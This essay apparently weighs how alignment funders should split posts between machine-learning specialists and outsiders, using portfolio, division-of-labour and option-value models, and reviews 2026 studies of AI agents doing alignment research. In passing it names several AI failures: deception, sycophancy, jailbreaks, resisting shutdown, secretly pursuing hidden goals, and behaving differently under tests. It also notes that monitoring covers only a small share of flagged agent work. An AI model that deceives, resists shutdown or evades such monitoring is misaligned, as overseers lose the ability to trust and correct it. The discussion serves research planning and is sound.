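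Byrnes's case rests on a disputed theory. Most evolutionary psychologists reject its claim that the cortex starts out with nothing learned. Even a supporter concedes, in an essay for Asterisk, that a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not help steer a superintelligence. Byrnes trained as a physicist, so working on the theory evidently doesn't require a neuroscience degree, although tracing circuits in mice requires a laboratory and people who can run it.

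### Machine-learning researchers may adapt fastest

The strongest objection to premise 4 is that the next method will probably come from machine-learning researchers, and that others in their field will learn it first. Machine-learning researchers at Google invented the transformer. LeCun and Silver, who are trying to replace language models, come from the same field. Olah's group published its first analysis of transformers within about a year of moving to Anthropic. A new method could therefore make the specialists' results obsolete without making the specialists less useful.

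In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers the objection that a new paradigm would be "just" another flavour of machine learning. He replies that learning algorithms can differ enormously, and that he expects the next one to be far harder to align. He may be right, but that does not show that someone from another field would cope better. He also expects that once researchers understand the brain's algorithm in outline, they will quickly pick up the details from some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers, but machine-learning specialists could read those papers too.

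Adapting takes time, however, so the strength of the objection depends on when the change comes. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that AI arrives in ten years, that a specialist delivers one result a year from the first year, and that an outsider delivers one a year from the third. If the method changes, the specialist's earlier results fall to 30% of their value and the specialist needs a year to retrain, while the outsider's results keep their full value.

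| Method changes | Specialist's total | Outsider's total | Value an outsider's result needs, relative to a specialist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| After year 5 | 5.5 | 8 | 0.69 |
| After year 9 | 2.7 | 8 | 0.34 |

If the change comes after nine years, the specialist has no time to use what they relearn, and an outsider is nearly as good a choice even if their results are worth only a third as much. So the ability to adapt would help least if a new method arrived as suddenly as Byrnes expects.

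The table's assumptions favor the outsider. If the outsider's earlier results also fall to 30% of their value, the last two figures rise to 0.93 and 0.87, and most of the advantage disappears. A neuroscientist who had prepared for the wrong design could easily lose that much. Such a loss is less likely for a psychologist who studies how people judge arguments, or a theorist who studies what a weak checker can verify. So premise 4 holds for outsiders whose problem stays the same when the method changes, provided the change comes too late for specialists to catch up.

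A funder could also look for people who have already changed field successfully. Irving got into machine learning through a start-up that tried to build autocorrect for computer code in 2014, and whose founders, he says, did not really know machine learning. After it failed, he joined Google Brain in 2015 to learn the subject, and three years later he published the proposal for debate.

### A small sample of survivors

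All this evidence comes from a single change, and neural networks were in use both before and after it. Under DeepMind's definition, the paradigm did not end. The cases are also not independent, since Christiano worked on both learning from preferences and debate. And people remember the work on learning from preferences because it succeeded, but have mostly forgotten the projects that failed.

A list written before the change is a fairer sample. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight research areas for MIRI, separate from its agent foundations work. On a generous count, half of the framings survived. Three have obvious counterparts in today's work on language models: getting systems to imitate people reliably, helping people oversee a system more capable than they are, and spotting cases that the training data leave ambiguous.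 A fourth, removing a system's incentive to resist being shut down, survives mainly in safety tests. The rest, such as measuring an agent's side effects or making it pursue its goal less single-mindedly, play little visible part in how developers train language models.

Someone could do the same exercise for every alignment paper from 2016 to 2018, recording each author's training and whether any developer still uses the result. Nobody appears to have done this, so we can't tell whether outsiders' work stayed in use after language models arrived more often than work by machine-learning specialists.

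## Hedging across disciplines: portfolios and option value

Spreading the posts makes sense because each extra researcher from the same group adds less than the one before. Uncertainty about the future, the reason given in Premise 5, is not enough on its own. If every extra researcher added as much as the last, the funder should give all 100 posts to whichever group had the better chance of being useful, however small its lead. With diminishing returns and illustrative numbers, outsiders get almost none of the posts if AI arrives in three years, about a third if it arrives in ten, and most if it arrives in 20.

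*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) makes an early version of the argument, but about assumptions rather than disciplines. It argues that because nobody knows how advanced AI will be designed, research teams should work under different assumptions, which makes it more likely that at least some of them are right. Two machine-learning specialists can do this within their own discipline if one studies language models and the other studies agents that plan with a world model.

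### Diversifying, hedging and keeping a choice open

People who say the field should hedge its bets may mean any of three things. A funder *diversifies* by spreading posts across disciplines because the mix achieves more in expectation than a single discipline would. A funder *hedges* by spending money on a less likely case to limit the loss if it happens, even if this makes the expected result worse. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until the funder knows more.

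Investors accept a lower average return for steadier results because a large loss hurts them more than an equally large gain helps. This reason for hedging does not carry over well to alignment. A funder who wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe values each percentage point of risk reduction equally, whatever the scenario, and has no separate reason to want steady results.

"Hedge" can also refer to two conflicting strategies. Ord uses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the essay that contains his forecast, to mean putting somewhat more work into the possibility that AI arrives early than the probabilities alone would justify. If the staffing argument's premises hold, that hedge favours machine-learning specialists, while a hedge against a change of method favours people from other fields. A funder with a fixed number of posts can't hire more of both.

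### Solving the 100-post example

As before, m is the number of posts for specialists. To keep the sum short, take one arrival date at a time and suppose that specialists help only if the method stays the same, and outsiders only if it changes. Then let

a = chance the method holds × chance specialists are in time

b = chance the method changes × chance outsiders are in time

If f(x) is the value of x researchers working on their own kind of problem, the funder wants to maximise

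a × f(m) + b × f(100 − m)

With constant returns, f(x) = x, so moving one post from specialists to outsiders always loses a and gains b. The best allocation therefore gives every post to specialists if a is larger, or to outsiders if b is larger.

With logarithmic returns, f(x) = log x, and one more researcher in a group of x adds about 1/x. Moving a post to the outsiders then loses a/m and gains b/(100 − m). At the best split the two are equal, which gives

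outsiders' share = b/(a + b)

The table assumes a 5% chance each year that the method changes. The chances of being in time are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the lead times, with outsiders far behind at three years and nearly level at 20 years.

| Arrival in | a (specialists useful) | b (outsiders useful) | Posts for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.86 × 0.80 = 0.69 | 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.03 | 4 |
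| 10 years | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 | 33 |
| 20 years | 0.36 × 1.00 = 0.36 | 0.64 × 0.95 = 0.61 | 63 |

A later date favors outsiders because they are more likely to be ready and the method is more likely to have changed. If the funder considers the three dates equally likely, a and b are the averages of the rows, and outsiders get 36 posts. That is slightly more than the average of 4, 33 and 63 because the later dates count for more, as research of either kind is more likely to be useful then.

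Real forecasts do not put equal weight on three dates. The three-year row can roughly represent arrival within five years, the ten-year row arrival in five to 15 years, and the 20-year row anything later.

| | Within 5 years | 5–15 years | Later | Posts for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 55% | 24% | 21% | 26 |
| Ord | 21% | 37% | 42% | 42 |
| Expert panel | 10% | 17% | 73% | 54 |

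Kokotajlo thinks AI will more likely than not arrive within five years, yet a funder who accepted his forecast would still give a quarter of the posts to outsiders. The 45% chance he gives to later dates justifies most of those posts, so a funder who planned only for his median date would cut them.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

Outsiders get four posts in the three-year case because log x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so the formula never leaves a group empty, however little its work is worth. Using f(x) = log(1 + x/10) instead allows a group to get no posts. This amounts to assuming that ten people already work on each problem, so the first new post adds a finite amount and the eleventh adds about half as much. Outsiders then get 120 × b/(a + b) − 10 posts, or none when that number is negative.

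The next table also relaxes the assumption that each group is useless in the other's case. In one row, specialists' work keeps 30% of its value if the method changes. In another, outsiders' work keeps half of its value if the method stays the same.

| Posts for outsiders | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| log x | 4 | 33 | 63 | 36 |
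| log(1 + x/10) | 0 | 30 | 65 | 33 |
| log x, specialists' work keeps 30% | 4 | 29 | 52 | 32 |
| log x, outsiders' work half as useful without a change | 14 | 46 | 68 | 46 |

The last row matters most for the dispute. The economist's contract problem stays much the same whichever method developers use, so the case for hiring economists hardly depends on a paradigm change. Neuroscientists who study reward in the brain fit the original assumption better, so a single value of b does not suit all "outsiders".

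A funder does not need the exact number. With log(1 + x/10) and ten years to go, any number of outsiders from 20 to 40 comes within 1% of the best expected value. Hiring none loses 13%, and hiring 30 with only three years to go loses 11%. Ten outsiders would be a cautious compromise, losing 3% with three years to go and 4% with ten.

Differences in productivity have little effect on the best split. With log x returns, doubling every specialist's productivity adds the same constant to their total however many there are, so the best split doesn't change. With log(1 + x/10), the same doubling lowers the ten-year figure from 30 outsiders to 28. A large productivity advantage matters much more when returns are close to constant.

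Other funders' choices can matter more than any of this, because diminishing returns depend on everyone who works on a problem, not just the people one funder pays. A sensible portfolio for the field can therefore require each small funder to hire only one kind of researcher. Suppose the field already has 270 specialists and 30 outsiders, so that this funder's 100 hires will bring the total to 400. If the ten-year numbers are right, about 132 of the 400 should be outsiders, and this funder should give all 100 posts to outsiders. If the three-year numbers are right, only 16 should be outsiders, and all 100 posts should go to specialists.

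### The price of a true hedge

Suppose the funder cares only about the worse of the two outcomes, the method holding or the method changing. With ten years to go and returns of log(1 + x/10), the funder would give about 65 posts to outsiders, which makes the two outcomes equally good. That is more than twice the number that maximizes expected value, even though the method has a 60% chance of holding. The hedge lowers expected value by about 10%.

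With three years to go, the same rule gives outsiders 92 posts, even though they have only a one in five chance of being ready. Because the rule adds people where results are worst and ignores how likely each outcome is, it assigns outsiders more posts as their chance of being ready in time falls. Nobody in the staffing dispute proposes this, but it shows why trying to be safe in every case is a bad way to decide whom to hire.

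### How researchers divide themselves

Most researchers choose their own problems, and the choice that looks best to each can be bad for the field. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher illustrated this with an invented community of chemists who want to find a molecule's structure. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess at the structure with toy models. Crystallography gives each chemist the better chance, so they all choose it. If it doesn't work for this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

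Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, supposed that n people using a method succeed with probability

p(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. With N people and two methods that have the same k, the best number for the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

To keep the algebra simple, he assumed that the two methods could not both succeed. This is true in the 100-post example because the way AI is built either changes or does not, so a and b can replace p₁ and p₂. With k = 0.02, 50 people give a group 63% of its full potential, and outsiders get no posts with three years to go, 32 with ten and 63 with 20. These results are close to the earlier ones. But if k is only 0.005, meaning that a group needs more people to reach the same share of its potential, specialists get every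 post in the ten-year case too.

The best split changes if a group achieves little until it reaches a critical mass. Kitcher modelled this with an S-shaped curve that levels off once a method has a certain share of the available people. If each method needs fewer than half of them, the community can fully staff both. If either method would need everybody, everybody should join the more promising one. Between these extremes, it may be best to understaff both. For example, with ten years to go and 60 people needed for each problem, the best split of 100 people is about 54 specialists and 46 outsiders.

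Hiring outsiders from many fields may leave each group too small to get going. Thirty-three posts divided among six disciplines come to five or six people each. A funder who expects groups to achieve little below a certain size should choose one or two disciplines and hire enough people in each, even though the result looks less diverse.

Kitcher's most surprising result is that selfish researchers may divide themselves better than high-minded ones. Suppose that they all want a prize, and that everyone who worked on the successful method has the same chance of winning it. A crowded method then gives each person a small chance, so some move to the less promising one. If a few people are enough to realise most of each method's potential, the moves stop when

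n = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂)

This is the same division as with logarithmic returns. In the ten-year case, about 33 of 100 prize-seekers would choose the outsiders' problems without any funder telling them to. Kitcher noted that a large community can still get stuck on one method when a researcher who switches alone would achieve too little to make the other method worthwhile. A laboratory head can solve this by switching a whole group at once.

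A deadline undermines Kitcher's result, which assumes that the ratio between the two methods' chances is the same over any period. In the example, a is 25 times as large as b with three years to go, twice as large with ten, and smaller than b with 20. Prizes also have deadlines. If researchers count only the credit they can earn in the next three years, about 4% will choose the slower problems, even if AI is ten years away. Long grants can correct this. Kitcher also warned that people may not move between fields because retraining is hard. Retraining is harder still when the move has to be quick.

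His model of choosing between two rival theories gives a deadline another role. Let q₁ and q₂ be the theories' chances of being true, u₁ the value of having had everyone on the true one from the start, and u₂ the smaller value of settling the dispute by pursuing both. If p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems, dividing people is better when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

With chances of 60% and 40% and p = 0.5, settling the dispute must be worth more than 40% of u₁. A near deadline lowers u₂, because there is less time to use the answer. Alignment researchers who disagree about why models misbehave can therefore have good reason to pursue both explanations if they have ten years left, but only the likelier one if they have three.

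### Diversity that ends in time

Even a field that divides its researchers well among approaches eventually has to concentrate on what works. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) uses the example of peptic ulcers. Researchers had two explanations, excess acid and bacteria, when a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients in 1954 and found no bacteria living there. His stain shows the responsible bacterium poorly, but the study was careful and widely read, and most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation for over 20 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who later established it, received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

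Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 49.9% of the time. In every round, each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, makes 1,000 attempts, and updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. The difference is so small that in a single round the worse method comes out ahead nearly half the time. When every scientist saw everyone's results, an unlucky run could make the whole community abandon the better method, and then nobody would collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. Communities in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours settled on the better method more often.

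Strong initial beliefs had a similar effect, because scientists who trusted their method did not give it up after one bad run. But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed, they often failed to agree within the simulation's 10,000 rounds. Diversity helped only if it lasted long enough to prevent a hasty choice and then ended.

Alignment researchers should still read one another's work. Zollman cautions that the size of the effect depends on how close the two methods are, and success rates of 50% and 49.9% are an extreme case. A more useful warning is that outsiders who stay in their own departments and publish in their own journals may hold strong views from their training and also hear little about results from AI companies, which is the combination that failed in Zollman's model. A funder who pays for different starting beliefs should also pay for people to test those beliefs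 against each other's evidence.

Zollman (2007) found a robust trade-off between how reliably a community reaches the right conclusion and how fast it gets there. A deadline makes speed more valuable. If an important experiment takes a year, alignment researchers may have time for fewer than ten rounds. Suppose the deadline is ten years away, developers need two years to adopt a finding, and moving people to the winning approach takes another two. That leaves six years to pursue rival approaches side by side. If the deadline is only three years away, there is no time to do this, and the field has to act on its best current guess.

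### Paying to keep a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave the classic account of why a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be slow to act irreversibly. They concluded that uncertainty about environmental damage generally justifies some restriction on the activity that causes it.

In the simplest version, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, a government can develop a piece of land now or later. Development is permanent. If the government leaves the land alone for now, it can decide later, when it knows what both uses are worth. A government that plans with average values from the start overlooks this advantage, which is

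option value = E[max] − max E

The first term is the expected value of choosing the best action after learning the facts. The second is the value of the action that looks best on average beforehand. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. But the government benefits only if it learns something and is still free to act on it.

Suppose a funder is hiring for one post. A specialist is worth 10 if the method holds and 3 if it changes, while an outsider is worth 2 if it holds and 10 if it changes. If the method has a 60% chance of holding, the expected value of hiring now is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 for the specialist and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 for the outsider. If the funder could wait until it knew whether the method would hold, it could make a hire worth 10 in either case. The option to wait is therefore worth 10 − 7.2 = 2.8.

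Whether the funder should wait depends on how much work is lost while the post is empty. If the loss is 2, waiting gains only 0.8, and if it is 3, hiring a specialist now is better. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies deciding when to invest, and Fisher argued that it is equivalent to his and Arrow's. According to Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, the two theories measure different things. Arrow and Fisher's option value is what learning adds for someone who has waited, which is 2.8 here. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting, which is 0.8 if the lost work is 2.

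Hiring researchers is also easier to reverse than building physical assets. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as a standard example of investments that owners can't readily convert to other uses. Researchers can move to other work more easily, and fixed-term contracts expire on their own.

Putting off hiring is harder to reverse than leaving land undeveloped. The land can still be developed next year, but a discipline that nobody funds will have no supervisors, no students and no list of promising problems when a funder wants it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the general point that a delay sometimes means missing a key window of opportunity. A funder who may want researchers from other disciplines later has to pay for a few of them now.

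Such a standing group is worth having as an option only under a fairly narrow condition. Let W be the warning time, from the moment when the funder can see that the method is changing until the deadline. Suppose that building a useful team from nothing takes five years, and that expanding a group of ten experienced people takes two. With more than five years' warning, the funder can wait and start from nothing. With less than two, even the standing group can't grow in time. The group makes a difference only if

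2 years ≤ W < 5 years

Ord argues in the Forethought essay that uncertainty about the date of transformative AI probably won't go away until it is upon us, when only the bluntest responses are still possible. If so, waiting to learn the date has almost no option value. A change in AI method may be easier to see coming than the date, since developers have to build and train a new kind of system before it can replace the old one. A funder could decide in advance what counts as a warning, for example that a second leading developer has moved its largest training runs to the new method.

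### A decision tree for the standing group

Suppose the deadline is ten years away and the method has a 40% chance of changing before then. The unit throughout is one specialist post held for the ten years, and all the values are illustrative.

- A standing group of ten outsiders costs 10, because specialists would otherwise hold those posts.
- A full team of 40 outsiders costs 40 if the funder hires it now, or 20 if the funder builds it after a warning, when the posts are needed for less time.
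- If the method changes and the full team is ready before the deadline, its work is worth 120. Otherwise the outsiders' work is worth nothing.

The funder first decides whether to wait, hire the group or hire the full team. The method then changes or stays the same. If it changes, there is a 30% chance of less than two years' warning, a 40% chance of two to five years, and a 30% chance of more than five years. Finally, the funder builds the full team if there is still time.

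Working backwards, a team that the funder builds in time is worth 120 − 20 = 100. The three choices are then worth:

- **Waiting:** 0.4 × 0.3 × 100 = 12, because only the longest warning leaves enough time.
- **Standing group:** 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 18.
- **Full team now:** 0.4 × 120 − 40 = 8.

The standing group is the best option because of the middle branch, where the warning is two to five years. That branch adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16, which is more than the group's cost of 10. If the branch's probability were below 25%, the funder should wait or hire the full team instead.

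The length of the warning therefore matters as much as the chance of a change. The table varies only the length of the warning. In the first column, the method changes at a rate of 5% a year without affecting the deadline, so most changes come early and leave plenty of time. In the last column, nine in ten changes come less than two years before the deadline and none comes more than five years before it, which is close to what Byrnes expects.

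| | Change unrelated to deadline | Warnings as in the tree | Mostly sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Standing group of 10 | 24 | 18 | −6 |
| Full team of 40 now | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the change is sudden, a small standing group is a worse choice than either a full team now or no team, though people who fear a sudden change sometimes suggest one as a precaution. A small group makes more sense if the change is gradual, as Greenblatt expects, but even then it is barely better than waiting if the change is likely to come many years before the deadline.

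The tree leaves out two benefits of the group. Its members would produce research that could be useful whether or not the method changes, and they would also produce information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe Arrow and Fisher's original case as "independent learning", in which the facts arrive with time whatever the decision-maker does. But a funder can't learn whether neuroscientists can help align AI just by waiting, because somebody has to employ some and see what they produce. People who study a rival method may also notice sooner that it is starting to work, which lengthens the warning. Both kinds of information are reasons to start with a small group, since ten people can reveal most of what 40 would.

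### Adaptable specialists as a cheaper option

The standing group may be an expensive way to stay flexible. A machine-learning specialist who can switch to a new method within a year or two also provides flexibility, at no extra cost, because the specialist does useful work on today's models in the meantime. Several leading researchers switched when language models replaced game-playing agents.

In the tree, suppose that adaptable specialists need the same two years' warning as the standing group, and that moving 40 of them to the new problems costs 20. If their work on the new method is worth a fraction s of what the outsiders' would be, the option is worth

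0.4 × 0.7 × (120s − 20)

This exceeds the group's 18 when s is above about 70%. If the next method comes from machine-learning laboratories, as the transformer did, specialists could easily reach that level or outperform the outsiders. The objection seems right for a change of that kind, and a funder would do better to select specialists for their ability to learn new methods than to keep a group of outsiders in reserve.

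But some useful knowledge takes longer to acquire than any warning is likely to allow. A specialist can learn a new training algorithm in months, but can't set up a mouse laboratory, breed the animals and trace a circuit for social reward in two years. If work on brain-like AI requires such results, s may be close to zero for specialists who start after the warning. Specialists are also more likely to share assumptions, so one misleading result could turn all of them away from the same promising idea, as Palmer's study did in ulcer research.

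The option argument supports hiring a few outsiders if a change of method would make their knowledge much more valuable and specialists couldn't learn it in time. Neuroscientists who study the brain's reward circuits are the clearest example. The argument gives little support to hiring a philosopher or an economist as insurance against a paradigm change, since the problems they work on would be much the same before and after it. The funder should hire them if their work justifies a post now.

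## Whether AI systems could finish slow research in time

If AI systems could finish slow research that people had only begun, long lead times would matter much less, and short timelines would be a weaker reason to avoid hiring theorists. Results from 2026 suggest that AI systems can already do useful alignment research when there is an agreed way to score the answer. The systems did badly on two open-ended research questions, which required judging what was worth trying and whether the result meant anything.

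### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, defends research that humans could not make practical for decades, even for people who expect AI soon. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will be able to carry on alignment research before the outcome is settled, with human help or alone.
2. People can direct these systems well only towards lines of research that somebody already understands fairly well.
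3. Where no such research exists, people have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue.
4. Partial progress made now therefore helps, even if its authors would never have finished the work.

Nesov mainly has agent foundations and decision theory in mind. Ord's case for slow projects depends on the chance that AI arrives late, but Nesov's argument would hold even if AI were certain to arrive early.

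The first step requires the AI to become good enough some time before the deadline. Research on how to align the first automated researchers cannot meet this condition, because developers need it before they put those systems to work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. People would still have to establish for themselves that the first generation is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Theory still unfinished at that point could help only with later generations.

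### The replies

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than none, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. In the earlier formula for partial results, unfinished work then keeps a fraction q = 0.1 of its value. A ten-year project keeps 34% of its value under Kokotajlo's forecast and 61% under Ord's, compared with 27% and 57% if unfinished work is worth nothing. With q this low, Nesov's argument matters mainly to people who are sure that AI will arrive before the project ends, because they would otherwise value the project at nothing.

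A figure like this doesn't require much pessimism. An AI system must be able to finish the work in time, somebody must run it on that work, and people must be able to tell whether the result is right. If each of these has an independent 50% chance, q is one in eight.

Another commenter worried that AI companies might reserve their research agents for their own projects. The agents would then probably never work on a theory that the companies' leaders don't respect, so theorists would need to spend much of their time making their work credible to those leaders. A third commenter replied that researchers outside the companies can buy access, since several companies are close to the frontier and only one has to sell. Others doubted that sales would continue, because a company might withhold a model that is very good at cyberattacks, or make more money by using it internally.

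There is now some evidence on both sides. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic says that only about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July. But theory may not need much computing power. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their two main agents $3,000 to run the model, and both spent less than half of it.

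Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, because the argument lets theorists keep doing what they already do. This is a good reason to check the premises carefully, but it doesn't make any of them false. Machine-learning specialists have a similar interest in believing that only work on current models matters.

A harsher critic wrote that the AI that people want to use as a research assistant is misaligned and untrustworthy. A more constructive comment was that if AI help is coming soon, the most useful things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it could work. On this view, a theorist with two years left should first define the problem and work out how to recognise a correct answer.

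Research that depends on slow measurements is a special case. One commenter pointed out that much research on ageing consists of collecting data about slow processes, and that collecting more data now will give AI more to work with. Similarly, in neuroscience, an AI system might work out a theory of social reward in a week, but it can't make mice mature faster. Nesov's argument therefore supports starting the measurements early, even if AI will do most of the analysis.

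### Research with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could mitigate ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure. The failures include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

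The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every one of them to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions.

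The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers paid their participants $150.

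The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each attempt and people could not test their ideas at all. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck helped. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. But it shows that an agent can do a lot of routine trial and error, which is a large part of a junior machine-learning specialist's work, for the price of a few hours of a specialist's time.

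Another part of the experiment nearly tests Nesov's argument. The researchers gave 30 new runs one human idea each as a starting point, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, which seems to count against Nesov, although both groups had first read the same survey of published research. In a single trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21% when the researchers left out the survey.

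The agents also stayed close to what they had read. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% built on one technique from 2023. Published work therefore seems to steer automated researchers, as Nesov assumed. This also gives some support to Charbel-Raphaël's fear that a flawed theory could mislead them. If most of a field's papers share a mistake, automated researchers may produce hundreds of variations on it.

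Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, whose model they tested. The company announced the study as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The paper's title describes the result better because it mentions only "well-characterized" failures. Someone had already identified each failure and built several tests for it, which nobody has done for failures that appear only in more capable models.

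### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each of two open-ended research questions and write a paper. The questions were central to two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data a model receives. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

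The agents did the engineering almost unaided. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the paper's reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

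More criticism did not help. AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws the human experts later complained about, but they listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over with a different approach. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Even so, the reviews describe such basic mistakes that bias is unlikely to explain the result. The result is weaker evidence about the next few years, because AI companies have already released stronger models.

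David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, has made his own forecast. In his moderate scenario, researchers can delegate open-ended machine-learning experiments to AI by mid-2027, but not a full cycle of research. In his aggressive scenario, researchers mostly or only manage AI systems by then.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area it measured. Anthropic also chose how to measure this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude rate how far it had automated them.

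Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a more revealing test of judgment, although Claude again did the grading. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models to suggest the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

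The same report describes a project in which Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% at a cost of about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

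OpenAI made similar claims in July, saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this contribution does not appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model.

All these figures come from companies that sell the models. They are consistent with the independent evidence on engineering, but they provide little information about whether AI can choose good research questions.

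### Two opposite effects on hiring

If AI does the engineering, machine-learning labour becomes cheap, and a funder may do better to hire people from other fields who can decide what to study. But somebody has to check the experiments AI runs, and that need could make experienced machine-learning specialists more valuable.

Suppose one alignment result takes 100 hours of human work (the figures are invented). Specialists spend 60 hours on engineering and 20 on checking, and people from other fields spend 20 deciding what to study and how to measure it. The table shows what happens when AI takes over the engineering.

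| | Deciding | Engineering | Checking | Specialists' share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| Checking takes as long as before | 20 | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| Checking takes twice as long | 20 | 0 | 40 | 67% |
| Checking takes four times as long | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80% |

Specialists keep their original share only if checking uses up all the time that AI saves. Otherwise, a funder with a fixed number of posts should move some of them to other fields. How many to move depends heavily on who does the deciding. If specialists do three quarters of it and checking takes as long as before, outsiders' share rises only from 5% to 12.5%.

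For known failures with good benchmarks, the evidence suggests that AI can supply machine-learning labour cheaply. The scarce skill is designing the benchmark. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to automate experiments first, because running them takes much the same abilities as ordinary AI development. He concludes that people should put more effort into specifying what the experiments should measure.

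People from other fields could help with this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often try to work out what a test measures followed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Psychologists have long dealt with participants who guess an experiment's purpose, so some of their methods may be useful. That is still a guess, because all 28 people in the study by Chen and colleagues were technical safety researchers, and their ideas did not improve the agents' results.

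For open-ended experiments on AI models, machine-learning judgment becomes scarcer. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed someone to tell them that their data were unsuitable and that they should start again. An experienced scientist from any field could have spotted the hand-picked examples, but recognizing that one paper mostly repeated earlier work took knowledge of the subject. Checking is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review, and people look at about 50 of them.

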